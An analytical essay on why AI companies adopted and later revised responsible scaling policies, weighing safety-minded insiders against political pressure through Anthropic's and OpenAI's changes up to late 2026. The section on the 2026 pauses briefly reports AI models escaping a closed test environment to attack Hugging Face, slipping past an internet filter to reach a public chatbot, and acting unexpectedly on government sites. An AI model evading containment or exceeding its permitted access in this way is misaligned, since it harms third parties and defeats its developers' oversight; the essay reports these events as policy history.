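Suppose that a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to an AI company. A careful company would run most of the tests anyway, so adopting a scaling policy costs it only another $20 million. A careless company would have to spend $150 million to comply. Only the careful company gains by adopting the policy, so outsiders can learn something from it. But if the careless company can publish the same document, do very little and spend only $5 million, both companies will publish and outsiders will learn nothing. The figures are invented, but the condition is general:

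cost to a careful company < value of the reputation < cost to a careless company

The first policies required some immediate work, such as frequent testing, better security and, at Anthropic, financial planning for a pause. Google DeepMind's framework probably required the least, because the company had already built many of its tests and left its safeguards loosely defined.

The largest possible cost of a scaling policy was the revenue a company would lose by withholding or pausing a model, but that loss lay in the future and might never happen. Critics of Anthropic's policy pointed out that its security requirements for the next level were a checklist, which the company could complete whenever it chose to spend the money. Adopting a scaling policy in 2023 therefore cost fairly little, and a careless company could have sent the same signal.

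Amodei has since listed nine decisions that he says cost Anthropic money. For example, the company had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattack. He thinks the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". As a signal, a delay like this costs much more than a published promise, but it came too late to explain the first policy.

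#### Who the signal was for

The case that companies wrote scaling policies with rivals in mind is clearest at Anthropic, where Amodei wanted an outside group to design the policy so that other companies would accept it. This counts against the idea that he mainly wanted Anthropic to stand out, because a policy that every company adopts doesn't distinguish any of them.

Customers are a less likely audience, because strict safeguards can put them off. Amodei says rivals sometimes use Anthropic's restrictions on biology as a selling point for their own models.

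The policy might have reassured investors who worried about lawsuits or scandals, but it also meant that the company might one day stop earning money from its best model, which could have put investors off. According to Amodei, one investor made Mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill SB 1047 outright.

Recruits were probably a more important audience than regulators or rivals. Many of the people who could build or test advanced models were afraid of them, and a company that ignored their fears risked losing them to one that did not. Habryka said in the 2023 dialogue that most people working on AI safety already worked at the companies building AI. An executive who did not fear catastrophe might therefore have approved a scaling policy to keep staff who did. Insiders would then still have caused the approval, but through their value as employees rather than by persuasion,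 and they would not have needed the surge.

### The authors' motives and the approvers' motives

Suppose a football club's doctor, who is afraid of brain damage, writes a rule that any player who is knocked out must miss the next two matches. The club's owner thinks she is exaggerating, but the league is considering a four-match ban, and he hopes a voluntary rule will make it drop the idea. He approves her rule after adding that the manager may make exceptions. The club has a concussion rule at all because of the doctor's fear, but it adopted the rule that season, and with a loophole, because the owner wanted to avoid the league's longer ban.

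Both accounts of the scaling policies can be true, because the people involved may have had different motives. Christiano's support for regulation does not show that Altman wanted it, and if Altman was trying to avoid a law, that would not make Madry's team insincere. Safety staff or evaluators wrote much of each text, so their beliefs are good evidence about the thresholds and tests. An approver's interests are more likely to show in the clauses on who can change or override the policy. In OpenAI's framework, for example, those clauses gave most day-to-day power to the chief executive.

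The distinction between writing a policy and approving it matters least at Anthropic, because Amodei helped write the policy and was one of the people with the power to approve it. He could have feared a catastrophe and also seen the commercial and political advantages of a policy. His work towards a cap on scaling in late 2022, before any government was pressing for one, suggests that the fear might have been enough without the advantages.

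Even at Anthropic, the people who write a document are not always the ones who approve it. Amodei says he went through SB 1047 repeatedly but never read the federal draft that leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the head of the company's federal affairs team, who described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language. Critics who treated every clause as a sign of Amodei's intentions probably overestimated how closely he had looked at the draft.

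### Telling sincere adoption from strategic adoption

| Trace | If leaders feared a catastrophe | If they wanted to avoid a law or look good |
|---|---|---|
| Loose wording and company control over changes | Likely, because the tests were new | Likely |
| Publication just before a summit | Likely, if staff used the deadline | Likely |
| General statements in favour of regulation | Likely | Likely, because they cost little |
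| Opposition to a law imposing similar duties | Less likely, unless the law was badly designed | Likely, if the aim was to avoid a law |
| Support for a law that burdens rivals more | Likely | Likely |
| Costly precautions that outsiders cannot see | Likely | Unlikely |
| Private messages about heading off a law | Possible, as an argument to win over colleagues | Likely, if the aim was to avoid a law |

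Costly precautions that outsiders cannot see are the most useful evidence in the table, because a company cannot impress people with something they do not know about. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 comes close to being such a precaution, because the company did not explain it publicly until March 2023.

OpenAI's little-publicized threshold for reviewing releases with Microsoft is another example, although Microsoft may have wanted the review to avoid embarrassment over its own products. OpenAI's later opposition to SB 1047 is evidence for the opposite view. Its leaders may have been willing to restrain themselves without wanting a government to do it. That would explain a private rule in 2022 and a published framework in 2023, but not why the company moved from one to the other.

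## What the later revisions show about who sustained the policies

In 2023, executives had reason to approve a scaling policy whether they feared a catastrophe or regulation. When governments later lost interest in regulating AI, only those who feared a catastrophe still had much reason to keep the policy. What the companies did with their policies after 2023 is therefore some evidence of why they adopted them.

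If insiders caused the scaling policies, the policies should survive a fall in political pressure but weaken when insiders leave or change their minds. If political pressure caused them, they should fade as it falls.

This persistence test can mislead even in the school example, because a rule may last for a different reason than the one it began for. The head may have introduced the ban to please parents and kept it because pupils began to learn more. A company can also keep a policy without making any decision, whereas scrapping one makes news. We learn more when a company spends money to follow its policy or takes back a promise.

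### When political pressure fell

Holden Karnofsky, who helped pitch scaling policies to companies in 2023, thinks the policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a political climate that put competitiveness and growth first and a Washington where safety had gained little traction. President Trump, who took office in January 2025, said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

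Pressure rose again in the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked or misused other organisations' computers and lawmakers pressed the companies to slow down. The best period for the test therefore runs from January 2025 to around mid-2026.

### OpenAI after its safety leaders left

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team responsible for the framework, moved to other research at OpenAI that summer.

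The framework stayed in place after the resignations of Superalignment's leaders and Madry's move. In an update for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still presented it as the guide to releasing its most advanced models. The resignations are a poor test of whether insiders sustained the policy, because Superalignment had only a small part in the framework. Madry's move is a better test, and the framework's survival after it seems to count against the insider explanation. However, he may have left behind colleagues who cared as much as he did.

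Outside pressure could also explain why the framework survived. OpenAI signed the Seoul pledges within a week of Leike's resignation. Dropping the framework soon afterwards would have broken a promise to governments and confirmed what Leike had said.

OpenAI loosened the framework in April 2025. It added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

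OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* keeps most of the original structure. It still restricts the release of models with "high" capabilities and the development of models with "critical" ones, and OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to accept their safety advisers' recommendations.

The clause looks mainly like a response to competition. Weaker political pressure probably made it easier to add, and Madry's successor had stepped down by then, so it fits both explanations. But insiders had already proposed this kind of flexibility. ARC Evals allowed for it in 2023, and Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, before Trump won the election. After that change, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company no longer needed an extreme emergency to relax its safeguards and could do so whenever another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about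 to, without equivalent protections.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model would be of little help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon.

Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs to screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. Staff had to add these to the systems that serve customers, handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, and get partners who sold access to the model to run the same checks. To protect the weights, the company limited how much data could leave its systems at once, which makes a very large file slow to steal. Karnofsky, who was advising on the policy by then, believes Anthropic would not have become so resistant to misuse without something very much like the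 policy. He is unsure the result was worth the effort, which makes his claim about the policy's effect more believable.

The trigger was internal, and it came when American political pressure was low. Anthropic could easily have decided that the model fell short of the threshold, because the evidence was too ambiguous for anyone outside to prove the company wrong. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

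This episode is the best evidence from after 2023 that insiders sustained a policy. Anthropic may have met the standard because breaking a public promise would have been embarrassing, but it had made that promise only because insiders persuaded it to or, in Dario Amodei's case, made the promise themselves. Anthropic says it met the standard at reasonable cost, so the episode does not show what the company would have done if the safeguards had been ruinous.

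### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the largest revision so far. Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, compared it with the earlier versions.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | No such promise |
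| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Theft of weights by states | A standard for Anthropic to meet at a higher level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A threshold at a model that could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, with a written case that the risks were acceptable | A threshold at a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one; the written case is now a recommendation for the industry |
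| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyberattack under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons, and sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. The larger change was for future models. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with looser requirements and will tighten them if competitors tighten theirs, or if it has a clear lead. It also promised to try to match any more effective safeguard a rival used, if it could do so at a similar cost.

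Anthropic runs most of the new checks itself. It sets the nonbinding goals in its roadmap and grades its own progress. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted a significant amount of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that nothing in the policy blocks the release of a finished model. He also wanted a firm commitment to keep the practical ability to pause.

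#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The company had hoped to use a crossed threshold to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the results were too uncertain to persuade them.

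Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the highest levels alone. According to a RAND report, protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also expected less careful companies to take the lead if it stopped while others continued.

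Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also argued that if Anthropic believes one company cannot solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

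Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the change as a sign that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Her explanation fits the timing well. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years, which means the company withdrew the promise to pause shortly before keeping it was likely to become expensive. But a company interested only in marketing would probably not have done so much work on its safeguards in 2025, or attracted so much criticism by openly withdrawing a popular promise.

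#### Karnofsky's change of course

Karnofsky led the revision. He began pushing for it in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic, and has accepted "significant responsibility" for it. Critics of the change pointed to his financial interest in the company.

Karnofsky argued that the old policy had begun to distort the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them. He did not think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted Anthropic to be able to report a high risk without being forced to stop.

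He also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good. Some companies close behind it would treat a pause as an opportunity. Because Anthropic could not prove the danger, its warning would look like a false alarm, and people might take later warnings less seriously.

Version 3.0 fits both predictions of the persistence test, so the test cannot show whether insiders or political support sustained the policy. The policy weakened when one of its main supporters changed his mind about how it should work, which suggests that insiders had sustained it. But part of his argument was that there was too little political support for slowing AI down, and he wrote that things might be different if governments were willing to treat AI like nuclear power.

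Karnofsky denied that a recent loss of hope for regulation had prompted the change, saying he had stopped expecting enough regulation some time earlier. The year he spent lobbying inside the company supports his account, but he began a month after Trump took office, so the political climate may have influenced him more than he recognised.

Version 3.0 shows more clearly which parts of the policy needed outside support. Anthropic kept its tests and existing safeguards in an unfavourable climate, and published more about its risks than before. But it gave up the promise that would have put it at the greatest disadvantage if rivals carried on developing AI. A defender of the policy, apparently Evan Hubinger, wrote after the change that the case for scaling policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

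#### Whether the pause had been a promise

Oliver Habryka, who had criticised scaling policies in 2023, objected that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. These conversations began because he thought Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance the state of the art. Employees told him that any such promise had been vague and the scaling policy was the explicit commitment he should hold them to. None of them said that it applied only if other companies did the same.

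Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he had always seen the policy as a first version, which the company could revise. He pointed out that his writing from the period described escape clauses and relied on government action rather than voluntary pauses. Habryka had exempted him from the complaint, saying Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him.

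Other critics said that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. He also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its policy whenever it liked, because this revision had taken a year of hard work.

He is right that the text allowed for revision, but a promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome restrains it much less than Habryka's contacts apparently believed. If those contacts were sincere, many safety staff mistook their leaders' current intentions for a firm limit. The dispute therefore bears on who controlled the policy as well as on who was honest. Employees could explain and defend the policy, but its survival depended on the people who could amend it.

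### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The other was early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack in the Preparedness Framework.

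Unlike the attack, which was already notorious, the test result was internal. This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to using its framework as intended, with a threshold helping to slow development. It happened two years after Madry moved to other work, so the framework no longer depended on him.

The cause of the September pause is harder to establish. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its argument for the run's safety had assumed this could not happen. The company stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

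Condon reported that the wider halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The internal failure explains why OpenAI stopped the first run, but public embarrassment may help explain why it stopped the others. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

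In September, OpenAI stopped because a control had failed, and then wrote new rules. No capability threshold seems to have been involved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It introduced these restrictions under a president who opposed slowing down, so it is unlikely to have been trying to please the White House. Pressure from Congress and the press remains a likely motive.

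Anthropic faced a different kind of pressure that autumn, some of it from former staff. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

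The word "quietly" is unfair to version 3.0, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation of what it was giving up. The share sale, a public event, prompted the statement. But the statement also complained about the weaker promises, which shows that dropping the stronger ones drew criticism even when Washington did not object.

Twelve days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve their alignment and the security of their weights, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that he described the decision as proactive rather than a response to an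 incident.

Some evidence supports his account. Amodei had called for a slower pace earlier in the autumn, and over the preceding months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. The decision was therefore probably not just a response to the statement. But the announcement came less than two weeks after a protest outside the company's offices. Anthropic's shares also rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, which makes the delay weaker evidence of conviction than if they had fallen.

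Anthropic paused for six weeks, nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause. Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a scaling policy. He may still be right, since the delay was short and Amodei did not say the policy required it. Anthropic's leaders did what they thought wise at the time, and Habryka feared that the earlier promise had committed them to nothing more than that.

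### How laws limit the test

The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California passed its law the following month. Since then, the survival of a published framework has not shown that anyone inside the company wants it, because the company may be keeping it to comply with the law.

The clearest period for the test is therefore January to August 2025, after political pressure fell and before these laws applied. During those months, OpenAI loosened its policy by adding a clause about rivals, while Anthropic carried out an expensive part of its own policy by strengthening its safeguards. That difference fits what is known about the companies' leaders better than it fits a general fall in pressure, but two events are very little evidence, and both companies could also see European rules coming.

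For later years, only the commitments that go beyond the law help show who sustained the policies. OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal duties and still uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that exceed them. Anthropic separates the two in a similar way. If either company abandoned its voluntary document and kept the legal one, that would be good evidence that outside pressure had sustained its policy.

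Even this comparison is becoming harder to make. Williams and Freund note that the contents of Anthropic's new risk reports broadly match what is already expected of developers in California and under the European code. Under the European code, companies should also go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which resembles the promise Anthropic dropped.
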